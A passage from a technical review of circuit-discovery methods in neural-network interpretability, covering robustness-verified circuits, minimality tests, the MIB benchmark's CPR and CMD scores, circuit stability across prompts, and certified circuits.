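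The experiments used four image networks with 8 to 72 components each. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters in the other three networks. The table compares two versions of greedy removal, one using an ordinary test on sample images and the other using proofs of input robustness. Circuit sizes are averages.

| Network | Size with ordinary test | Share found robust | Size with proofs | Time with proofs |
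|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed on some inputs close to the images it had used. The circuits found with proofs were all robust by construction and needed at most about three more components on average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation were robust to changes in the patch values.

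The tolerance strongly affected circuit size even in these small networks. With proofs of input robustness, the digit circuits averaged 22.0 neurons when the correct digit's logit could differ by 0.5, but only 12.3 when it could differ by 3.

Combining the two guarantees can also make the faithfulness test monotonic. If the range of patch values includes every value that a component can take on the tested inputs, adding the component to the circuit only replaces an arbitrary allowed value with one that was already allowed, so the worst case cannot get worse. Suppose a network has only A, B and C, and the patched value of B can be anything from 0 to 0.5 and that of C anything from −0.5 to 0. The circuit A then has a total between 0.5 and 1.5, so it fails. Only the full set of three passes, because the patched values of B and C no longer have to be zero at the same time.

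The proof of monotonicity depends on two assumptions that may not hold in a deep network. The first is that if different inputs produce two sets of patch values, a single input in the range can produce both sets together. The second is that components inside the circuit keep the values they have in the full network, although a patched component that feeds into them may change those values.

With a monotonic test, Hadad and colleagues can also search for the smallest circuit without trying every subset. They look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose the behaviour requires component P and at least one of Q and R. The blocking sets then include {P} and {Q, R}, so the smallest circuit consists of P and either Q or R.

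They tried this on 50 digit images, using blocking sets of up to three components. The smallest collection that includes a member of every known blocking set gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. If that collection passes the faithfulness test, it is a circuit of the smallest possible size. Some collections did pass, and some circuits from greedy removal matched the lower limit. But each image required thousands of queries to the verifier. GPT-2 small has about 450 times as many edges as the largest of the four networks has filters, and verifying transformers is still very difficult.

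### Testing published circuits for unnecessary parts

Wang and colleagues asked for less than local minimality when they tested their 26-head IOI circuit. For each head $v$ in the circuit $C$, they looked for a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$\big| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \big| .$$

If $K$ is empty, this measures the effect of removing $v$ alone, as a test of local minimality does. A larger $K$ also lets backup heads pass, because if $K$ contains one of two interchangeable heads, removing the other breaks the behaviour. This suits researchers who also want a complete circuit.

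Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's own class as $K$ for most heads, and chose $K$ more carefully for the others. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, or about 0.04. The effect was small for some heads, and the test does not show that the circuit is the smallest possible. The circuit is not subset-minimal if faithfulness means having a logit difference close to the full model's. The simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers has fewer heads and came closer to that value, so it passes any such test that the 26-head circuit passes.

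A cutoff such as 1% is arbitrary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a minimality test that compares the effect of each edge with the effects of edges that have no special reason to be in the circuit.

1. Add a random path to the circuit.
2. Remove a random edge from the added path and measure how much the circuit's score changes.
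3. Repeat this with other random paths to see how large such changes usually are.
4. Remove each of the circuit's original edges in turn and compare the change with those from step 3.

If removing an original edge changes the score no more than removing a randomly added edge does, the original edge is probably unnecessary. Because the test removes one original edge at a time, it cannot detect a cancelling pair such as B and C. It may also flag an edge as unnecessary when its backup is in the circuit, although that edge would pass Wang and colleagues' test.

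Shi and colleagues also tested whether circuits perform as well as the full model and whether removing a circuit eliminates the behaviour. They applied the tests to four circuits from trained models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and induction) and two that the Tracr compiler had built into small transformers. The Tracr circuits fully met the criteria, while the other four met them to varying degrees. Adolfi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that current searches often return circuits that are not minimal.

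### How the faithfulness target changes comparisons

Researchers sometimes use circuit size to judge which of two models has the simpler mechanism, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) found that the answer can depend on the faithfulness target. The study compared two copies of GPT-2 small that were trained further on the same text. One copy's token embeddings were also altered slightly during training, in directions chosen to make prediction harder. Both models still solved more than 99% of the IOI prompts.

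The study ranked each model's edges with EAP-IG and measured the faithfulness of circuits made from the highest-ranked ones.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model therefore has the smaller circuit at a target of 70% but a much larger one at 95%. Its faithfulness hardly rises between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so raising the target from 87% to 91% makes its circuit about eight times as large.

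The adversarially trained model reaches 95% faithfulness at 2,000 edges but only 92% at 4,000. Because adding edges can lower faithfulness, the smallest circuit that reaches a target may be smaller than a tested circuit that misses it.

The advantage at high targets appeared in more than one pair of models. All four adversarially trained models that met the study's requirements needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90%, compared with 4,000 for the standard model. At 95%, all four needed 2,000. In another pair, trained on different text, the standard model needed 8,000 edges at 95% and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000. However, the study measured each model's circuits only once, on 200 prompts, so it gives no estimate of how much the sizes would vary with other prompts.

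The study also did not test whether removing edges from the selected circuits would break them, so these figures are not the sizes of minimal circuits under any of the four definitions. Removing unnecessary edges might shrink one model's circuit more than the other's and change the comparison again.

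## How the methods compare on a shared benchmark

The best method at one circuit size or faithfulness target may not be the best at another, and papers rarely test on the same prompts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses the same prompts, ablation and metric for every method and tests each one at many circuit sizes. GIM, RelP and the ensemble methods all have scores on its circuit track. The track separates good methods from bad ones, but its two summary scores depend mostly on very large circuits, and many of the gaps between the leading methods are too small to rank them.

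### Tasks, models and test sets

The circuit track uses four language models, but only on tasks where a model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Sentence about Mary and John | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Pick the colour of a box that the prompt describes as brown | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
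| ARC Easy | School science question with four options | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| ARC Challenge | Harder question of the same kind | Llama-3.1 8B |

Every clean prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, so all methods are tested on the same pairs. Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set, and can measure the results on a public test set. They can use a private test set only by submitting circuits to an online leaderboard. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 prompts in each test set, while MCQA has 110 and 50.

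None of these models has a known correct circuit, so the benchmark also includes a fifth model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain one. For this model, which comes from the InterpBench collection, they measure the area under the ROC curve for the circuit's edges.

### Two scores for a whole curve

MIB has one score for finding components that help with a task and another for matching the full model's behaviour. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

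$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big| 1 - f(C_k) \big|\, dk .$$

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. The benchmark measures faithfulness at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the two metrics usually describe different circuits.

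Methods that score nodes are tested on the same scale, with each node counting as all of its outgoing edges. A small edge limit is therefore very restrictive for these methods. A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges cannot include a layer 0 head.

### Scores for the main methods

The table gives the CPR for the three combinations of model and task on which exact patching was fast enough to run. All the methods ablate with corrupted values.

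| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
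| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over inputs, had a higher CPR than EAP on all eleven combinations of task and model in the benchmark. The gain was largest on IOI in Gemma-2, from 1.29 to 3.20, and smallest on MCQA in Llama-3.1, from 1.00 to 1.05. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP did no better than random scores.

EAP and EAP-IG score similarly on CMD. Averaged over the eleven combinations, CMD is 0.075 for EAP, 0.068 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs and 0.095 for EAP-IG with interpolated activations. The small advantage of interpolating inputs over EAP comes entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5, where interpolating inputs gives 0.02 and EAP gives 0.15. Without that combination, EAP would be slightly ahead, averaging 0.068 against 0.073. Interpolating activations does about as well as interpolating inputs on most combinations but much worse on science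 questions in Llama-3.1, with 0.30 against 0.11 on ARC Easy and 0.37 against 0.22 on ARC Challenge.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that edge scores generally beat node scores, but MCQA in Llama-3.1 is a clear exception. Node scores with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87 on that task, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG, even though the size measure makes small node circuits very restrictive.

The methods rank differently again on the model with a known circuit. The area under the ROC curve was 0.81 for EAP-IG with interpolated activations, 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, which had the best average CPR of the three. Random scores should average 0.50 on this test, but the published figure is 0.44. The 0.02 gap between the last two methods, measured on one small model, is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

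### Why exact patching can lose

Exact patching had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small but scored below EAP-IG on both tasks in Qwen-2.5. This looks odd because EAP-IG only approximates the effect that exact patching measures directly.

One reason Mueller and colleagues give is that they ran exact patching on fewer examples than the gradient methods, because it takes a forward pass per edge. An exact effect measured on a few prompts can be a worse estimate of the average effect than an approximate one measured on many.

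The other reason is that exact patching measures each edge's effect in isolation, so it can miss edges that back each other up, while EAP-IG can still give such edges a substantial score. This difference would remain even with unlimited compute. The benchmark results don't show how much each reason contributes, but running both methods on the same prompts would separate them.

### What the area measures reward

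CPR and CMD average faithfulness over circuit sizes, giving much more weight to large circuits than to small ones. Both join the measured points with straight lines, so each size has a weight of half the distance between its two neighbours. The 1% circuit lies between 0.5% and 2%, so its weight is 0.0075. The 50% circuit lies between 20% and 100%, so its weight is 0.40, over fifty times as much. The five sizes up to 2% have a combined weight of 0.034.

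Most of the score therefore comes from circuits much larger than those researchers usually try to interpret. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with 50% of the edges has about 16,000 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2%, or 325 to 650 edges.

The consequences follow from the definitions alone. Consider three hypothetical methods:

- Method A's circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% onwards.
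- Method B's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.95 at every size below the full model.
- Method C's circuits recover nothing until they contain every edge.

The last column below shows what CMD would be on a logarithmic size axis, where the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. Dividing by the length of the axis keeps the value between 0 and 1 for these methods.

| Method | CPR | CMD | CMD on a logarithmic axis |
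|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.037 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Method A fails completely at every circuit size a researcher might hope to understand, yet its CMD is slightly better than method B's. Method A's CMD rounds to 0.03, the published score for EAP and both versions of EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small. Method B would be far ahead if circuit size were measured on a logarithmic axis.

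The published results for random scores agree with this arithmetic. A random circuit in GPT-2 small should behave much like method C, and its CPR and CMD on IOI are 0.25 and 0.75. Several node-level CPRs are also close to 0.25, which suggests that those circuits recovered almost nothing until they contained most of the model.

CMD alone can't rule out that the leading methods fail on small circuits as method A does. It can also hide real improvements. On IOI, EAP-GP's circuits were about 18 percentage points more faithful than EAP-IG's when 97.5% of the edges were removed, but a gain that large at all five sizes up to 2% would improve a method's CMD by only 0.006. Researchers interested in small circuits should therefore compare the faithfulness curves or use a different axis, such as the logarithmic one available in the AutoCircuit library's area function, documented in *Area under curve*.

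Above 1, a higher CPR does not mean that a method's circuits describe the model better. A method whose circuits matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, but on IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 1.20 and exact patching 2.30. Since the full model always contributes a faithfulness of 1, exact patching's smaller circuits must have averaged about 2.7. They favour the right name much more strongly than the model does, because a signed ranking adds the components that oppose that name last.

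Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting opposing components. The objection has some force if the aim is to judge the methods' scores. But if the aim is to match the model, the penalty is appropriate, because a circuit with an opposing head and too few helpful ones is a poor match.

The penalty is also small when it affects only small circuits. In the earlier example with four heads, faithfulness under the absolute ranking went from 0.75 to 0.13, then to 0.63 and 1. If these were the circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of the edges, and all larger circuits had a faithfulness of 1, the CMD would be 0.003. Opposing components can raise the CMD much only if they still distort circuits with a large share of the edges.

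### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was a clear winner. The edge-selection entry from Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores, and the hybrid ensemble from Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR scores.

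Nikankin and colleagues' entry has published CMD scores for nine combinations of model and task, and eight are within 0.01 of the scores for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. The ninth, MCQA in Llama-3.1, is much worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. On the same combination, the entry's CPR was better than EAP-IG's, at 1.22 compared with 1.05, so a method can be good at finding helpful components in a model and poor at reproducing the model's behaviour.

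The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. It did well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CPR was only 0.35, close to that of random scores, and its CMD was 0.57. Results on GPT-2 small alone therefore seem to be a weak basis for recommending a method.

The comparison with older methods also has a problem. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as coming from the private test sets, but their figures for EAP-IG are identical to the public-set figures that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original benchmark. The new entries and the older methods therefore seem to have faced different prompts. Mondorf and colleagues give separate private-set scores for EAP-IG, which allow a fairer comparison. These are the results for MCQA in Qwen-2.5:

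| Method | CPR, private | CPR, public | CMD, private | CMD, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 1.19 | 1.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each MCQA test set has only 50 prompts, and switching sets changed CPR by up to 0.20 and CMD by up to 0.03. The hybrid ensemble beats EAP-IG in CPR by 0.04 on the private set and 0.06 on the public one, which is too little to rank the two methods. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they could not precisely reproduce the benchmark's baseline scores, which makes small gaps on the public sets even harder to interpret.

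The hybrid's lead on IOI in GPT-2 small is more convincing. Its CPR was 2.43 on the private set, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG, and 2.23 on the public set, compared with 1.85. Both sets have 1,000 prompts, and the gap between the methods is several times as large as the difference between EAP-IG's scores on the two sets. But the methods' CMD scores on the same task differ by only 0.01 on each set, and a different method does better on each.

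Arad and colleagues did not compare runtimes. This matters because the hybrid requires running all three EAP variants and Edge Pruning, while some of its gains over EAP-IG are negligible. Many scores are missing for the larger models, so a team's average over the combinations it submitted cannot be compared with an average over all eleven.

### GIM and RelP on the benchmark

GIM has the largest reported improvement among the edge-scoring methods. On the public test sets, Edin and colleagues measured an average CPR of 2.13 over all eleven combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs and 0.93 for EAP. GIM scored higher than both on every combination. On MCQA in Qwen-2.5, it scored 2.47, more than twice EAP-IG's 1.16. That gap is far larger than the changes between test sets in the table above.

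GIM also needs only one backward pass, so extra compute does not explain its higher scores. Its lead was smaller on other tasks, such as arithmetic in Llama-3.1, where it scored 1.09 to EAP-IG's 0.99. Edin and colleagues compared GIM only with methods that score edges. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, GIM's CPR of 1.65 was lower than the 1.87 that MIB lists for node scores with integrated gradients.

GIM did about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from opposing ones, which improves a ranking by signed score but not one by absolute score. If so, GIM is a good choice for finding the edges that support an answer, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect its circuits to match the model more closely than EAP-IG's. The team that developed GIM produced these scores, so an independent run on the private sets would make the ranking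 more secure.

Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on MIB. Edin and colleagues make a similar claim for GIM, but they do not compare it with RelP, so their results cannot show which is better. Both methods hold the normalisation divisor fixed and halve some gradients, but they treat attention and activation functions differently. A direct comparison would help to show whether these differences matter. The MIB leaderboard could provide one under equal conditions, since it remains open and scores all new entries on the private test sets.

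## Whether the same task yields the same circuit

Every method on MIB uses the same prompts, so the scores don't measure whether a method would find the same circuit from other prompts for the same task. If a new sample or a different setting yields different edges, part of the circuit may reflect the sample or setting rather than the model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the edges often change a great deal, but it is harder to establish why.

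### Three explanations for differing circuits

The scores may be noisy. Gradient estimates have errors, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces mainly to the layers after the patched component, and an average over a sample differs from the average over all prompts. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average scores of 0.50 and 0.46. Suppose also that each edge's score has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are 0.050 and 0.046, and if the errors are independent, the weaker edge ranks higher in about 28% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens.

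The model may also have interchangeable edges, such as the two edges of an OR gate. ACDC keeps one of them, and which one it keeps can depend on small changes in the prompts. Or the model may use different mechanisms for different inputs, so the circuit depends on the mix of prompts in the sample.

Researchers usually compare circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A low index is consistent with all three explanations, but other tests can help distinguish them.

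| Explanation | With many more prompts of each kind | When each circuit runs on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | The circuits converge | Accuracy falls only if the noise removed important edges |
| Interchangeable edges | The circuits may go on differing | Both circuits still work |
| Different mechanisms | Each kind of prompt settles on its own circuit | Accuracy falls |

### How much EAP-IG's circuits vary

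Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of uncertainty. They first measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds further variation.

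These figures are for single prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts divides the standard deviation by 10, so edges with large scores should stay in the circuit, and most changes should involve edges with scores near the cutoff.

They then looked at whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. For each circuit they measured the error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Their published averages include subject–verb agreement for the bootstrap samples and new datasets but not for the paraphrases, which makes paraphrasing look less harmful than it is. The table therefore averages only the five combinations of model and task included in all three tests.

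| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Bootstrapping changes the circuits most, which is odd because it only redraws the same prompts. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, which adds some noise. But on IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the average error was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets, and it varied little within either test. Redrawing prompts can hardly cause a gap that large, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too. The overlap of 0.43 is therefore a doubtful measure of sampling noise.

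Many of the circuits were also tiny and unfaithful. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven versions of the method gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, with errors of 0.69 or more. In circuits this small, a few edges change the overlap a lot. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 0.56. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the overlap was 1.00, but EAP-IG's circuit had only one edge.

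The seven versions differed in their scoring method, their replacement values and how they combined scores. Some shared hardly any edges. The version that averages the clean and corrupted gradients had an overlap of 0.07 with the median circuit. Yet all five versions that used corrupted values had the same error, 0.69, and the same KL divergence to two digits. With an error this high, it seems more likely that none of the five circuits reproduces the behaviour than that they are interchangeable.

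The results for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small are more encouraging. The circuit changed a great deal with the settings, but only within a small part of the graph. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once, the 330 circuits they found used only 464 of the 32,491 edges between them. Of these edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the edge from the MLP in layer 10 to the output appeared in 91.5%.

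They recommend that researchers run the whole method on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average overlap and the variation in the error. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, show what happens when these change, and vary the strength of the corruption. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuits changed with the amount of noise.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task passes, and its circuit has a single edge, so overlap means little without the circuit's size and faithfulness. They also stress that instability does not prove that a model has several valid circuits, because noise could also cause it.

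### Different edges for the same copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests circuits on each other's prompts. The main task is to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

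| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Word frequency only slightly affected which edges ACDC kept. Two circuits from the same frequency band differed almost as much as two from different bands. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. Even so, circuits in all five models were about as accurate on another sample from their own band as on the sample they came from, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

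The edges that vary between conditions must matter as a group, because in Pythia 1.4B the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. One would expect this if the model has several routes for the same information and ACDC keeps different ones each time.

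*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports that edges specific to one band give other bands 81–97% of the benefit they give their own. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds. The reported gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the common core, including many that other bands share.

The averages also obscure an exception in Pythia 1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rare words. They did not find the same pattern on subject–verb agreement. Even if rare words only need more edges of the same mechanism, the circuits for common words lose too much accuracy on them to be fully interchangeable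 with the circuits for rare words.

Other checks support a single mechanism. The researchers swapped internal activations between frequency bands and found them interchangeable. They also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. An inability to detect separate mechanisms is therefore unlikely to explain the negative result on word frequency. But the tests ignore token positions and features inside components, so the model could still treat rare words differently at those levels.

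EAP-IG gave a similar result, with each circuit having an advantage of at most 4.6 points on the band it came from. But its circuits performed poorly when they were the same size as ACDC's, with accuracies of 2–15% in the four larger models. They needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

### Why the level of evaluation matters

A node-level test can hide these differences because it leaves all of a node's outgoing edges intact if the circuit contains any of them. Suppose one circuit contains the edge from head A to head B and another contains the edge from A to head C. The test keeps both edges in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two circuits.

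Node-level testing can also make an incomplete circuit look faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia 1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and 85 percentage points higher in the node-level test. In Pythia 70M, the gap was 22 points.

### Cases that may involve different mechanisms

Changing the structure of a prompt may alter the circuit more than changing its words. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Franco and colleagues traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in three models. The circuits fell into families according to the sentence template, including the order of the names. Miller and colleagues had likewise found that the faithfulness of the published IOI circuit depends on name order. But Franco and colleagues did not test one family's circuit on another family's prompts, so the families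 could be variants of one mechanism.

A fixed set of inputs does not guarantee a unique circuit either. In earlier work, Méloux and other colleagues searched exhaustively through small networks trained on Boolean functions, where every input is known and there is no sampling noise. They found many circuits that reproduced the output without error, and the number grew quickly with network size.

### Consistency within a task and specificity to it

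Li and Subramani asked whether the prompts of one task share a circuit, and whether it differs from the circuits of other tasks. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit was the set of units kept for at least half of the prompts. They measured how much of each prompt's circuit the task circuit covered, then set the task circuit's units to zero and compared the damage with that from removing another task's circuit.

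| Measure, using EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference was larger with RelP, but still only 5.4 points. Neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, as they had been with RelP, except that removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not lower accuracy on IOI.

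The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The head-and-MLP circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A large overlap between the circuits for two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

Most of the shared units were whole MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start-of-text token. Units that belonged to only one task's circuit rarely had effects specific to that task. The exception was addition. Removing the units exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

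An MLP that every task needs may still receive different information in each, so two tasks can share nodes but use different edges. The lack of specificity in sets of components may not extend to the edge sets that EAP selects. Setting whole MLPs to zero is a drastic intervention, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

The neuron results fit all three explanations. Each prompt's circuit comes from the scores on that prompt alone, so noise is greatest. Neurons may also be interchangeable, and two science questions may rely on different facts. Smaller units alone don't solve the problem, since sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

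### Certified circuits

One response to instability is to keep only the edges found in most samples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with any discovery method, including EAP-IG.

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Find a circuit from the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
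4. Keep an edge only if a statistical test shows that its true rate of inclusion is above a threshold $\tau$.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ edited prompts, which leaves the same prompts as in the original dataset. The edits can therefore lower an edge's inclusion rate by at most $1-p^r$. If the rate starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1-p^r) \ge 0.5$. Solving for $r$ gives the formula.

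For IOI in GPT-2 small, $\tau$ was 0.90 and $p$ was 0.95, so $r$ is 9. Nine edits could lower an edge's rate from 0.90 to 0.53. The edge would still appear in a majority of the circuits but would fall below the 0.90 threshold. The proof guarantees that the majority vote on each certified edge stays the same, with 99.9% confidence for all edges together. It does not guarantee that a new run of the procedure would return the same circuit, although the theorem is worded as if it did.

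The certified circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG alone. On held-out IOI prompts, both reached 100% accuracy, the certified circuit with 12.9% of the edges and EAP-IG's with 30%. On Greater-Than, they needed 1% and 4% respectively. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuit was 91% accurate and EAP-IG's was 85% accurate. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because Anani and colleagues report the best of nine settings of $p$ and $\tau$ for each task.

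Some of the guarantees cover 42 to 59 edits to a dataset of only 100 prompts. They use a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of samples. These guarantees therefore depend on how the program handles an empty sample. If it redraws empty samples, the deletions are no longer independent and the proof does not directly apply.

The extra computation can be modest, because a program can score each prompt once and reuse the scores in every sample. On an image network, 1,000 samples took 2.4 times as long as a single run.

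A stable circuit is not necessarily faithful, since a method that always returned the same useless edge would be certified. Voting can also remove interchangeable edges that the behaviour needs. If a search keeps one of two such edges in half of the samples and the other in the rest, neither passes the threshold. The Pythia 1.4B circuits illustrate the risk. Edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the accuracy, while edges found in at least three kept almost all of it. The certified GPT-2 circuits avoided this problem, perhaps because EAP-IG scores each edge separately and can keep both interchangeable edges.

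### Gradients shared across paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which looks for what the gradients of differently worded prompts have in common. It ranks components without using corrupted prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, SCA averages the gradients of five paraphrases with respect to the model's weights. It then treats the heads and the MLP of each layer as separate blocks.

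In each block, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for at least 95% of the squared size of the 100 averaged gradients. With $\bar g_i$ for the block's gradient on example $i$, the score of a unit $u$ is

$$I(u) = \left\| \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{\bar g_i}{\|\bar g_i\|} \right\| \cdot \frac{\|U_u\|^2}{d_u} ,$$

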